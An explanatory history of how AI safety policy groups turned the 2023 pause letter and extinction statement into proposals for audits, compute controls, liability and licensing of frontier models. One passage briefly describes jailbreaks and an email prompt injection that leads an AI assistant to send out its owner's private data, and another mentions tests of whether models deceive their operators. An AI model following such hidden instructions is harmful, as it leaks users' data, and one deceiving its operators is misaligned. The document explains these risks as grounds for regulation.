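# How policy organizations turned AI catastrophe warnings into government proposals in 2023

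## The warnings of 2023 and the organizations that acted on them

In 2023, two short public statements warned that advanced artificial intelligence could endanger humanity. In March, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months (the "pause letter"). On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a single sentence that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (the "extinction statement"). Neither text contained draft legislation. A handful of policy organizations (non-profits that research or advocate government policy) wrote detailed proposals and took them to governments in Washington, London and Brussels.

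These organizations had an opportunity because AI had gained attention so suddenly. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a markedly stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote in its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) that governments and companies felt pressure to act but were unsure what to do, and that concrete policy proposals were "in short supply". His organization produces such proposals, so it had an interest in saying so.

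### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, though the press reported it a week later. The signatories' main request was that every AI laboratory stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. If the companies could not arrange a pause quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, strict enough that any system following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories said they did not want AI development in general to stop.

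One long sentence near the end lists measures for permanent governance: new regulators for AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks that distinguish real content from synthetic, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. None of these items specifies a number, an agency or a legal power. The institute put its specific recommendations in a separate paper.

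Those who signed the letter included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize); Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Elon Musk; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI; and three researchers at Google's laboratory DeepMind. Hendrix (2023), in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, counted more than 1,000 names on 29 March. Two days later Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, put the figure above 30,000, but the institute's copy of the letter from 5 May gives 27,565. Vetting may explain the drop. In March the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, had vouched specifically for the top signatories (Carrier Management, 2023).

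The organizers probably did not expect the laboratories to comply. In the same newsletter, Akhil asked readers how likely it was that companies under commercial and geopolitical pressure would pause. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the institute, said in September that he had backed the letter to make experts' fears known and to see how people responded (Future of Life Institute, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI*, 2023). Tallinn already knew that no pause had happened, but his remark is consistent with the doubt Akhil had raised.

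Some objections came from researchers whose work the letter cites. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, complained that the letter was unclear about what it covered, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Other critics accused the institute of putting imagined apocalypses ahead of present harms such as racist or sexist bias. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argued instead that six months was far too short and that the pause should have no end date.

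### The extinction statement

The signatories of the 22-word extinction statement say that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other risks to whole societies. They do not propose any measures or address anyone in particular.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was deliberately short. In the preamble, the organizers explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement could open up discussion and let experts see how many others shared the worry. In the announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, they said they hoped to move extinction risk further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can voice in politics without seeming eccentric.

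Because the statement was short, a much broader range of people signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) leads with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Microsoft executives also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Other signatories included US Representative Ted Lieu and several professors at Chinese universities. The center confirmed signatories by email or personal contact.

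Bengio, Russell and Mostaque signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. Altman and Bill Gates signed only the extinction statement, in May. In April, Altman had said the pause letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and Gates had said that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem. Neither objection applied to the extinction statement, a single sentence that ranked the risk among other priorities but called for no specific action. This also meant that officials who took the warning seriously got no next step from it.

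### The organizations

The Future of Life Institute is mainly a campaigning organization, but it also makes grants. Tallinn, Aguirre, the physicist Max Tegmark and two others founded it in the United States in 2014. Its *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists 21 staff and spending of $16.3 million, including $9.9 million on grantmaking and $2.2 million on policy work. By 2023 the institute relied on a 2021 gift from Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Its *Finances* page calls Buterin its largest donor "by far" and says he has no role in its decisions. Early press coverage presented the institute as Musk's, and ThePrint carried a report that the European Union's lobbying register showed the Musk Foundation as its primary funder. Musk did pay for its first grant programme. The annual report puts income for 2023 at about $625,000, while the accounts the institute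 filed in the German parliament's lobby register show $4.87 million in contributions. These figures are hard to reconcile, but by either one the institute spent far more than it raised, and its net assets fell from $11.6 million to $1.2 million during the year.

The Center for AI Safety does technical research and advocacy and trains newcomers to the field. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, co-founded it in 2022 and directs it. Its main known funder in 2023 was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) records $1.4 million in February, mainly for a fellowship for philosophers, and a second Good Ventures entry records $4 million for general support in April, the month before the extinction statement. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023* (2023)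 describes a final grant of $1.9 million as roughly one year of operational support.

In Britain, the Centre for the Governance of AI does research, gives advice and trains people. It began at Oxford University, became a separate organization in 2021 and had 25 staff by May 2024. It spent $3.9 million in 2023, and Open Philanthropy was its largest funder to date. The centre reports more than 60 research outputs between January 2023 and March 2024, but its training programmes may matter as much. It gave 24 people three-month fellowships in 2023, twice as many as the year before, and former fellows have taken jobs in the UK government, at think tanks and at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

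The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is smaller and closer to officials. It is a think tank in Whitehall, the London district of government ministries, and its legal entity dates from November 2019, according to Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited*. Its co-founder Sophie Dannreuther had worked across seven government departments, according to *Sophie Dannreuther*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, a 2023 recommendation to donors, lists nine staff, who divided their time between AI, biological risks and the government's general handling of risk. The Future of Life Institute gave it $769,000 in 2023. EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* shows that the think tank had already received more than $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Tallinn. Open Philanthropy's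 *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* (2024) shows that the funder's large grant, £4 million over three years, came only in August 2024.

So the four organizations had separate staffs and different methods, but much of their money came from a few technology fortunes.

Several others appear in the story:

- RAND, a large American research institute, has advised the US government, above all the military, since the 1940s.
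- The Center for AI Policy was a small advocacy group that started in Washington in 2023.
- ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center in California, tested models for dangerous abilities with the help of $1.4 million from the Future of Life Institute; it is now the independent organization METR.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which dates from 2000, concluded around 2023 that further AI development would lead to human extinction by default, and turned from technical research towards policy and public argument.

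### Four technical terms

A foundation model is trained on very broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. GPT-4 is an example, unlike a program that only analyzes chest X-rays. Frontier AI means highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The definition includes models not yet proven dangerous because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, and a regulator who waits for proof may act too late.

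Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For language models a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. The Future of Life Institute suggested training compute as the yardstick for "more powerful than GPT-4". But OpenAI had withheld the details of GPT-4, as Akhil noted at the time, so outsiders could only estimate where the line lay. Mitchell's complaint had some force.

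An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. A capability test might check whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, while a test of tendencies might check whether it deceives its operators when it has the chance. In 2023 ARC Evals was building capability tests and planned to add tests of tendencies later. The Future of Life Institute described one aim of the work as creating measures "that labs can make commitments around".

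### How a proposal reaches government

In Washington, Congress writes statutes, agencies make rules under them, and the president can direct agencies by executive order, so an outside organization can take a proposal to any of the three. In London, the government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and controls most of the legislative timetable, so ministers and their officials matter more than individual members of Parliament.

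Consultations are the most open route. A US agency publishes a request for comment, and anyone may reply in writing before the deadline. British departments do much the same with white papers and calls for evidence. The Centre for the Governance of AI answered requests from the White House science office and the Commerce Department. For a hearing, a congressional committee invites its chosen witnesses, takes a written statement from each and questions them in public. It can then draft a bill. A British select committee also takes written and oral evidence, but it can only make recommendations.

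Private advice is less visible. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Our Work* describes much of the centre's activity as workshops, briefings and reports for the UK government. The Centre for the Governance of AI wrote memos for British policymakers and lent staff to the science and technology department, where they helped carry out policy as well as recommend it. Washington has roughly equivalent fellowships, which place outside specialists in congressional offices and agencies.

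Anyone can compare a consultation response with the eventual rule. Memos and secondments usually leave no public text to compare, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from reports that the organizations write partly for donors.

### March to December 2023

- **22 March:** date on the pause letter. On 29 March, as the press reports it, the UK government publishes an AI policy paper promising to avoid "heavy-handed legislation", in the words that GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) quotes.
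- **4 May:** Vice President Kamala Harris meets the heads of four AI companies at the White House.
- **16 May:** Altman testifies before a US Senate subcommittee.
- **30 May:** the Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement.
- **June:** Prime Minister Rishi Sunak confirms that Britain will host a global summit on AI safety in the autumn.
- **21 July:** seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
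- **13 September:** US Senate leaders hold the first of nine AI Insight Forums, closed meetings with invited experts that run until December.
- **22 September:** the six months that the pause letter asked for run out. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who signed it, complains in the Future of Life Institute's release that "no new laws have passed".
- **30 October:** President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI.
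- **1–2 November:** 28 countries attend the summit at Bletchley Park, north-west of London, and Britain launches its AI Safety Institute.
- **8 December:** negotiators for the European Union's Parliament and member states agree on the AI Act.

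## How the statements became lists of policy demands

The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a 14-page brief for governments, came out on 12 April, three weeks after the date on the pause letter. The institute wrote it to be useful "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call". It made seven recommendations:

1. Independent auditors should test general-purpose models, models that took large amounts of computing power to train, and systems likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. Developers could not deploy these without a certificate from an accredited auditor.
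2. Organizations should get large amounts of specialized computing power only after a full risk assessment, and sellers of chips and cloud computing should check who their large customers are.
3. Every country should have an AI agency with the power to audit systems and act on the risks it finds.
4. Developers of general-purpose AI, and of AI for critical functions, should be strictly liable for harm, so that a victim would not have to prove negligence.
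5. Developers should have to embed a hidden mark in their models so that they can trace leaked copies. Meta's language model LLaMA had leaked in early March.
6. Governments should spend more on technical safety research, including at least a quarter of the resources of any new national AI laboratory.
7. Governments should support standards for telling real content from synthetic, and chatbots should have to disclose that they are not human.

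The Future of Life Institute's brief expands on six of the seven items in its original letter. It splits the item on watermarking in two and drops the last item, which called for institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. The brief is more specific than the letter, naming a share of a budget, a standard of liability and an authority to withhold computing power, but it gives no figure for how much computing power counts as "large".

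### Where the recommendations came from

The institute took most of these proposals from others, whom it credited in footnotes. The idea for an agency came from the economist Anton Korinek, who proposed an American "AI Control Council" in *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*, published by Brookings in December 2021. His main example was Facebook, whose system for choosing posts pursued users' attention at the expense of much else, including teenagers' mental health. The council could decide which advanced systems to oversee, using measures such as computing power or the number of people affected. It could also order impact assessments and audits, curb the risks they uncovered, and publish the lessons.

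The institute adopted all four powers almost unchanged, along with Korinek's example of checking biomedical tools for their potential to create new pathogens. But it proposed Korinek's American council as a model for every country. It also left out Korinek's rule that existing regulators would keep responsibility for their own areas, with the council only advising. Under that rule, for instance, the road-safety agency would still handle crashes by driverless cars.

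The case for controlling computing power came from evidence that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and several employees of Anthropic, a leading AI company, sent to a British government review in August 2022. In that evidence, *Future of compute review*, Whittlestone and colleagues (2022) argued that a government can monitor computing power more easily than data, algorithms or talent, because it is easy to measure and few organizations supply or use it on a large scale. The institute repeated the point in nearly the same words in its demand for controls on leading AI companies.

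The British review did not take up the idea. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2023), in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, called this a missed opportunity. Their group now included an author from OpenAI as well as researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI and Cambridge. They wanted companies to report training runs to the government, and thought the runs might later need a licence.

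A third source, Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), was only weeks old. It set out a way for inspectors to check whether anyone had used a large stock of AI chips to break rules on training. In a footnote, the institute describes this as "a detailed system", but Shavit offered a high-level design with unsolved technical problems and warned that many chips already sold could not support it. The institute also changed how the scheme would work. Shavit's chips would store occasional traces of their activity for an inspector to examine later, whereas the chip software in the institute's brief would "alert regulators" to unauthorized training runs, which is harder to build.

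The institute's other recommendations drew on the draft EU AI Act, existing Californian law on chatbots and an American task force's plan for shared research computing. The institute told policymakers that its recommendations "largely reflect a broader consensus among AI policy experts", but cited no evidence of such a consensus.

### The paper of 30 May

Seven weeks later, on the same day as the extinction statement, the Future of Life Institute published a second list. In *FLI on "A Statement on AI Risk" and Next Steps* (2023), the institute wrote that it "did not develop this statement" but strongly supported it, and that governments should therefore act at once.

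The first demand was for international agreements like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological ones. The second was for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check what countries do with nuclear material.

Within each country, the institute wanted an approval system like the US Food and Drug Administration's for medicines. Auditors would examine a developer's safety and security arrangements before a large training run. Above some threshold of capability, the developer would need permission to deploy the system, and would have to show that it posed no undue risk and that its expected benefits outweighed its harms. Monitoring would continue after release. The institute also wanted to prohibit open release of the most powerful models, which would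 let anyone download and modify them, unless developers met especially strict safety and ethics requirements. Finally, it wanted a pause on systems well beyond the current state of the art. It set no end date for this pause, unlike the pause letter, which had a six-month limit.

This list was tougher than April's. It replaced certification by an auditor with prior approval, and it would have required developers to make a case for the benefits of their systems as well as their safety. It no longer included liability, research funding or watermarks.

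The signed sentence contains none of these demands. It only ranks AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the institute treated that ranking as a guide to regulation. The regulatory parallel may be a good one, but it needs a separate argument, because someone could rank AI alongside nuclear war and still doubt that rules written for uranium would work for software, which people can copy in seconds.

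### What the signatories had agreed to

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had deliberately kept measures out of the extinction statement. According to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, he did not want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because it would dilute the message. The aim was to unite people who might disagree about the specific risks or how to prevent them. John Mecklin, writing in the *Columbia Journalism Review* in 2023, also attributed the statement's brevity to disagreement among the signatories about the threat and the remedy.

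The statement is therefore not evidence that its signatories favoured any particular law. Some had reasons for signing that had little to do with AI policy. The environmentalist Bill McKibben told Fortune (*Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, 2023) that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years ago and hoped it might deal with one such problem in time. That is a reason to take a warning seriously, but it doesn't show what he thought of drug-style approval for AI models.

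The pause letter is a less clear-cut case. Its signatories signed a text that mentions auditing, liability and the tracking of computing power, so it is fair to say they backed those ideas in outline, but they did not sign up to strict liability or to chips that report to regulators. The Future of Life Institute drew this distinction itself at first, warning in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its explanations of the letter did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

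*Policymaking in the Pause* has no such warning. It opens with a full page of quotations from Bengio, Russell, Mostaque, Marcus and two others, and the introduction mentions "over 20,000" people who joined the call for a pause. The quotations are about haste, secrecy and the lack of regulation. Only Bengio comes close to a specific recommendation, asking for better ways to audit large systems. The institute presented the seven recommendations as its own, but a busy official could easily have thought that the famous people quoted endorsed them.

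Signatories' own public remarks are better evidence of the policies they supported than their signatures. Altman told a Senate hearing in May that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems, and that testimony alone made it accurate to call him a supporter of licensing. Most signatories left no comparable record.

The institute later avoided the difficulty by putting the measure in the text people signed. Its 2025 letter called for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and had more than 50,000 signatories when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported on it.

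### The Center for AI Safety looks for common ground

The center's own first list was much more modest. The one-page Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* is undated, but it quotes a brief from April 2023 and promises fuller recommendations soon. It sets out three proposals that other people had already made:

- Companies that build AI systems should face legal liability for harm.
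- Regulators should scrutinize how companies develop their models, including the data they train on.
- People should be able to step in and override the decisions of high-risk systems.

The center took the first two proposals from the AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society and concentrates on harms already under way, and the third from the draft EU AI Act. It chose AI Now deliberately, because some critics had accused the organizers of the pause letter of neglecting present harms. The center's staff wrote that safety and fairness researchers wanted much of the same regulation. Laws would have a better chance of passing if both groups pressed for them.

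The brief they quoted is *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023). Timnit Gebru had co-written the paper on the dangers of language models with Margaret Mitchell, who complained about the pause letter. The brief concerned a gap in the European Commission's original draft of the AI Act, which placed most duties on whoever put an AI system to a high-risk use and so effectively exempted the developers of general-purpose models. Gebru and colleagues argued that some harms, such as hateful output or leaks of personal data, arise from choices during development, and that a company further down the supply chain cannot fix them. They also wanted to stop developers from escaping responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer.

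More than 50 people and organizations signed, according to the AI Now Institute. The signatories included Hendrycks, six people from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. These signatures are more informative than those on the extinction statement because the signatories endorsed five specific positions. The signatures also show that the two camps were less divided on European law than their quarrel over the pause letter suggested.

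The center gave each proposal it borrowed from Gebru and colleagues a second purpose. Its staff wrote that closer oversight of training data would reduce bias and protect copyright, but would also slow "the dangerous pace of AI capabilities research". Gebru and colleagues had not argued for slowing research. The center also did not quote their fifth point, which warned that narrow methods of testing could turn regulation into a "superficial checkbox exercise". Many safety organizations would soon rely heavily on testing.

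The center went further in a consultation by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. The agency asked how to hold AI developers to account, and whether audits or licences should be compulsory. The NTIA counted more than 1,440 comments, about 175 of them from organizations or people writing on their behalf. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #12*, the center supported licensing in its submission because it could reduce the pressure on companies to race ahead and cut corners. The newsletter added that current proposals would cover only a handful of systems, such as GPT-4 and Google's PaLM, so start-ups would probably not be covered. Anthropic proposed that the government rely on independent auditors instead.

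Licensing was not one of the shared demands. Gebru and colleagues had asked for accountability throughout development, but not for a ban on building models without permission.

### Asking experts about each measure

The Centre for the Governance of AI avoided the trouble with signatures by asking people about each measure separately. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts to take a survey between 26 April and 8 May, and 51 replied, a response rate of 55.4%. "AGI", artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Respondents rated each of 50 statements about what the companies trying to build AGI should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

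The researchers thought safeguards could become law in stages. Companies would try out different ones, the best would spread, standards bodies would write them down, and legislators would make them compulsory. The survey was mainly meant to help the best safeguards spread.

On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed somewhat or strongly with each practice, and 4.6% disagreed. Several practices had 98% support, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits, and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The average score for the 50 statements was 1.39.

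Support was weaker for two statements that involved governments. The statement that companies should register large training runs with a state body scored 1.1, and the one that they should notify a state body before releasing a powerful model scored 0.9. On notification, respondents from AI companies averaged 0.5 and academics 1.5, though in such small groups the difference was not statistically significant. Reporting accidents to governments and other companies scored much higher, at 1.7, as did pausing development if a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities, at 1.6. That pause is conditional, unlike the one in the pause letter.

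Twenty-five of the experts worked at AI companies, 13 in academia and 13 in civil society. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and none gave an affiliation with OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta. The list also includes Stuart Russell, RAND's chief executive Jason Matheny, two people from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, one from the Centre for the Governance of AI itself and two from Open Philanthropy, the centre's largest funder. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that they had probably favoured people they knew, and suggested that future surveys could also include specialists from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety. They also suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement. It is easier to agree that companies should take "extensive measures" to assess risk than to agree on which measures, or on who may stop a release.

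Company employees agreed with the statements more than academics did, averaging 1.54 compared with 1.16. The researchers suggested that people closer to the technology see more need for safeguards. Another possible reason is that the researchers took many of the statements from what the companies were already doing or planning, so employees could agree without asking their companies to change much.

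The survey partly supports the Future of Life Institute's claim of a consensus. Nearly everyone in a small, closely connected field thought that companies should commission outside audits, but the survey did not cover whether the law should require them to.

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI took that step in July, when the White House science office asked the public for national priorities on AI. In *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) asked the government to require developers of frontier models to assess risks, give outside experts access, follow shared rules on release, monitor for new dangers and meet cybersecurity standards. They cited the survey as a contribution to standards, but they also wanted developers to report training runs above a certain size, which resembles one of the survey's less popular items. They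 proposed a know-your-customer rule for companies that sell very large amounts of computing power, whereas the survey had covered only screening the users of finished models.

The tone is far more cautious than the Future of Life Institute's. They wrote that deploying a frontier model "may require a license" in future, but they were unsure whether the next generation of models would justify one. They suggested beginning with a voluntary scheme for sharing information, and they did not ask for a pause. According to a note on the cover, the four writers spoke for themselves and not for their employer.

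### Who asked for what

The table covers the documents described above. A dash means the document contains no such demand, which does not imply opposition to it. The last column combines the 2022 evidence on computing power with the 2023 response. Both had co-authors from elsewhere.

| Measure | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety | Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI | Centre for Long-Term Resilience and co-authors |
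|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Compulsory audits and certificates | Regulators examine development and training data | Compulsory review by outside experts | — |
| Computing power | Access only after a risk assessment; customer checks | — | Reports of large training runs; customer checks | Tiered monitoring; reports of training runs |
| Licence or prior approval | Yes, before deployment (May) | Yes, for frontier models | Perhaps later | Perhaps later, for training runs |
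| Liability | Strict, for general-purpose AI | Yes, with no escape by disclaimer | Useful but insufficient alone | — |
| New national agency | Yes | — | — | — |
| Open release | Prohibited for the most powerful models unless strict conditions are met | — | Not always desirable; no ban requested | — |
| Human override | — | Yes, for high-risk systems | — | — |
| Public support for research | More money for safety research | — | — | More computing power for academics |
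| International measures | Treaties and a body like the nuclear agency | — | Work with allies on standards | — |
| Pause | Yes | — | — | — |

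## Licensing the most powerful models

Licensing would give governments more control over AI companies than any other proposal on these lists, apart from a pause. A company would need permission from a public body before releasing certain models, and perhaps even before training them. Drug makers, airlines, power stations and banks already work under similar rules.

In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) described what such rules might look like for AI. Its 24 authors included Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, four people affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI, and several academics. Eight listed an affiliation with an AI company or its research arm: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere's research laboratory. According to a note on the first page, being an author did not mean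 endorsing every claim and did not commit anyone's employer.

### How a licence would work

A licensing law must define which models need a licence. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to cover frontier AI and leave out narrow systems, such as a program that designs toxic molecules, which they thought more targeted laws could handle. A developer needs to know before training whether the law applies, so the test cannot depend on what the finished model can do. Their simplest suggestion was a compute threshold, such as 10²⁶ operations, perhaps more than anyone had yet used to train a model. They found none of the options fully satisfying. Some of the group would have preferred to cover any model that went beyond existing capabilities, so that the regulator would not have to judge its danger first.

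A developer might need one licence to train a model and another to release it. To get the training licence, it might have to show that it could protect the model from theft, kept a register of safety incidents, and had assessed the risks of the planned training run. The government could license either the company or the particular project.

To get permission to release, the developer would have to meet a set of safety standards. It would test the model for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its users and developers intend. Outside experts would need enough access, money and time to check the results. The findings would then determine how the company could release the model. Anderljung and colleagues sketched four levels:

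| Assessed risk to public safety | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers primary-school biology questions | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that summarizes scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Close monitoring, perhaps for 12 months, and limits on who may receive a copy of the model |
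| Some severe risks, some safe uses | An assistant that helps to design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Release with safeguards, such as identity checks on users and a ban on some applications |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release; the developer secures the model and considers deleting it |

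Only the risk a model adds counts, so a model is not dangerous merely because it repeats weapon instructions that are already easy to find.

After release, the developer would have to repeat a lighter version of the assessment regularly, such as every three months, and before any large update. It would also need the legal and technical ability to withdraw the model at short notice. A regulator could fine a company that broke the rules, name it publicly or revoke its licence. Anderljung and colleagues left open which agency should hold these powers.

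### Why they wanted rules before release

Many existing and proposed rules applied to particular uses of AI, such as policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues thought these rules would miss some of the gravest risks because of three problems with frontier models.

Anderljung and colleagues called one difficulty the "unexpected capabilities problem." A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills can improve abruptly. In several language models this happened with arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers dispute whether such jumps are real. Models can also gain abilities after release. Users discovered that telling a model to reason step by step improved its answers, and a model can do more when it has a calculator and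 a search engine. Flaws can also surface late, as when a user found, years after GPT-3 came out, that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

The deployment safety problem is that a developer who knows about a dangerous ability may still fail to stop users from using it. People find "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email, so that an AI assistant reading the message sends out its owner's private data. Stricter filters don't fully solve this, because the same skill can produce a company newsletter or propaganda, and the harm often depends on facts outside the conversation.

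The proliferation problem is that copies and imitations of a model spread through open release, theft and competing research. Meta's LLaMA was on public websites within a week of its announcement. DeepMind had a model that outperformed GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, and an outside group needed two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one costs far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could build it.

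These problems make each other worse. If a company releases a model without knowing about a dangerous ability, criminals may have copies before anyone finds out, and fining the company will not get them back. This is the best reason for requiring permission before release instead of punishing harm afterwards. It applies most clearly to models that people can download. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June 2026, although a thief might still have a copy.

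### A conditional case for licensing

An agency that grants licences needs something to measure models against, and in 2023 the available tests were crude. Anderljung and colleagues therefore proposed three building blocks, with licensing only one option within the third:

1. Researchers, ethics and safety experts, academics and consumer representatives would develop safety standards, which could later become law.
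2. Regulators would gain visibility into what companies were doing, through disclosure, compulsory reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
3. Governments would secure compliance with the standards, whether by encouraging voluntary certificates, by giving a supervisory authority the power to impose fines, or by requiring licences.

Anderljung and colleagues argued that governments could start on standards and visibility at once, but that licensing was "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and weaker rules looked inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk, though they also doubted that self-regulation would be enough.

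If licensing did become necessary, they saw good reasons to cover training as well as release. Someone could steal a model before its release. Companies also try out unreleased models on their own staff and on paid testers, and might never sell some models. Regulating this early has precedents. In the United States, the builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to test it, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

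*Frontier AI Regulation* attached conditions to licensing and argued for preparing for it rather than for immediate licensing. The Future of Life Institute had attached no such conditions when it called on 30 May for an approval system like the one for medicines.

### The senators' framework and their later bill

Licensing already had prominent supporters in Washington. Altman had proposed it to a Senate subcommittee in May, and Anderljung and colleagues quoted RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, as saying "we need a licensing regime". The public also seemed receptive. Anderljung and colleagues cited two American polls in which 52% and 70% of respondents favoured prior approval for certain AI systems.

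On 8 September 2023, the subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, announced a framework for an AI law. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*. The framework, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, would have made companies register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The body could audit companies that applied for licences, and people harmed by AI could sue, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*. In *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, Blumenthal and Hawley also asked developers to disclose essential information about their training data and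 the limits of their models.

The senators went further than Anderljung and colleagues, who did not think any model then in use, including GPT-4, had shown sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues also excluded narrow systems from their definition, which would rule out most facial recognition. But the senators offered far less detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the government would have to define the key elements of the technology before it could license the firms developing it.

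The Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organization that campaigns on AI, jointly supported the framework. The Center for AI Policy also supported it.

No licensing bill followed that year. In April 2024, four other senators published a framework limited to the largest models and to biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. They had not yet decided between a dedicated agency and a coordinating body, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office.

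Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject on 29 September 2025 with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Their bill covered systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure Anderljung and colleagues had used as an example. Developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over code, training data and the model itself. Anyone who released a covered system, including as an open model, without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

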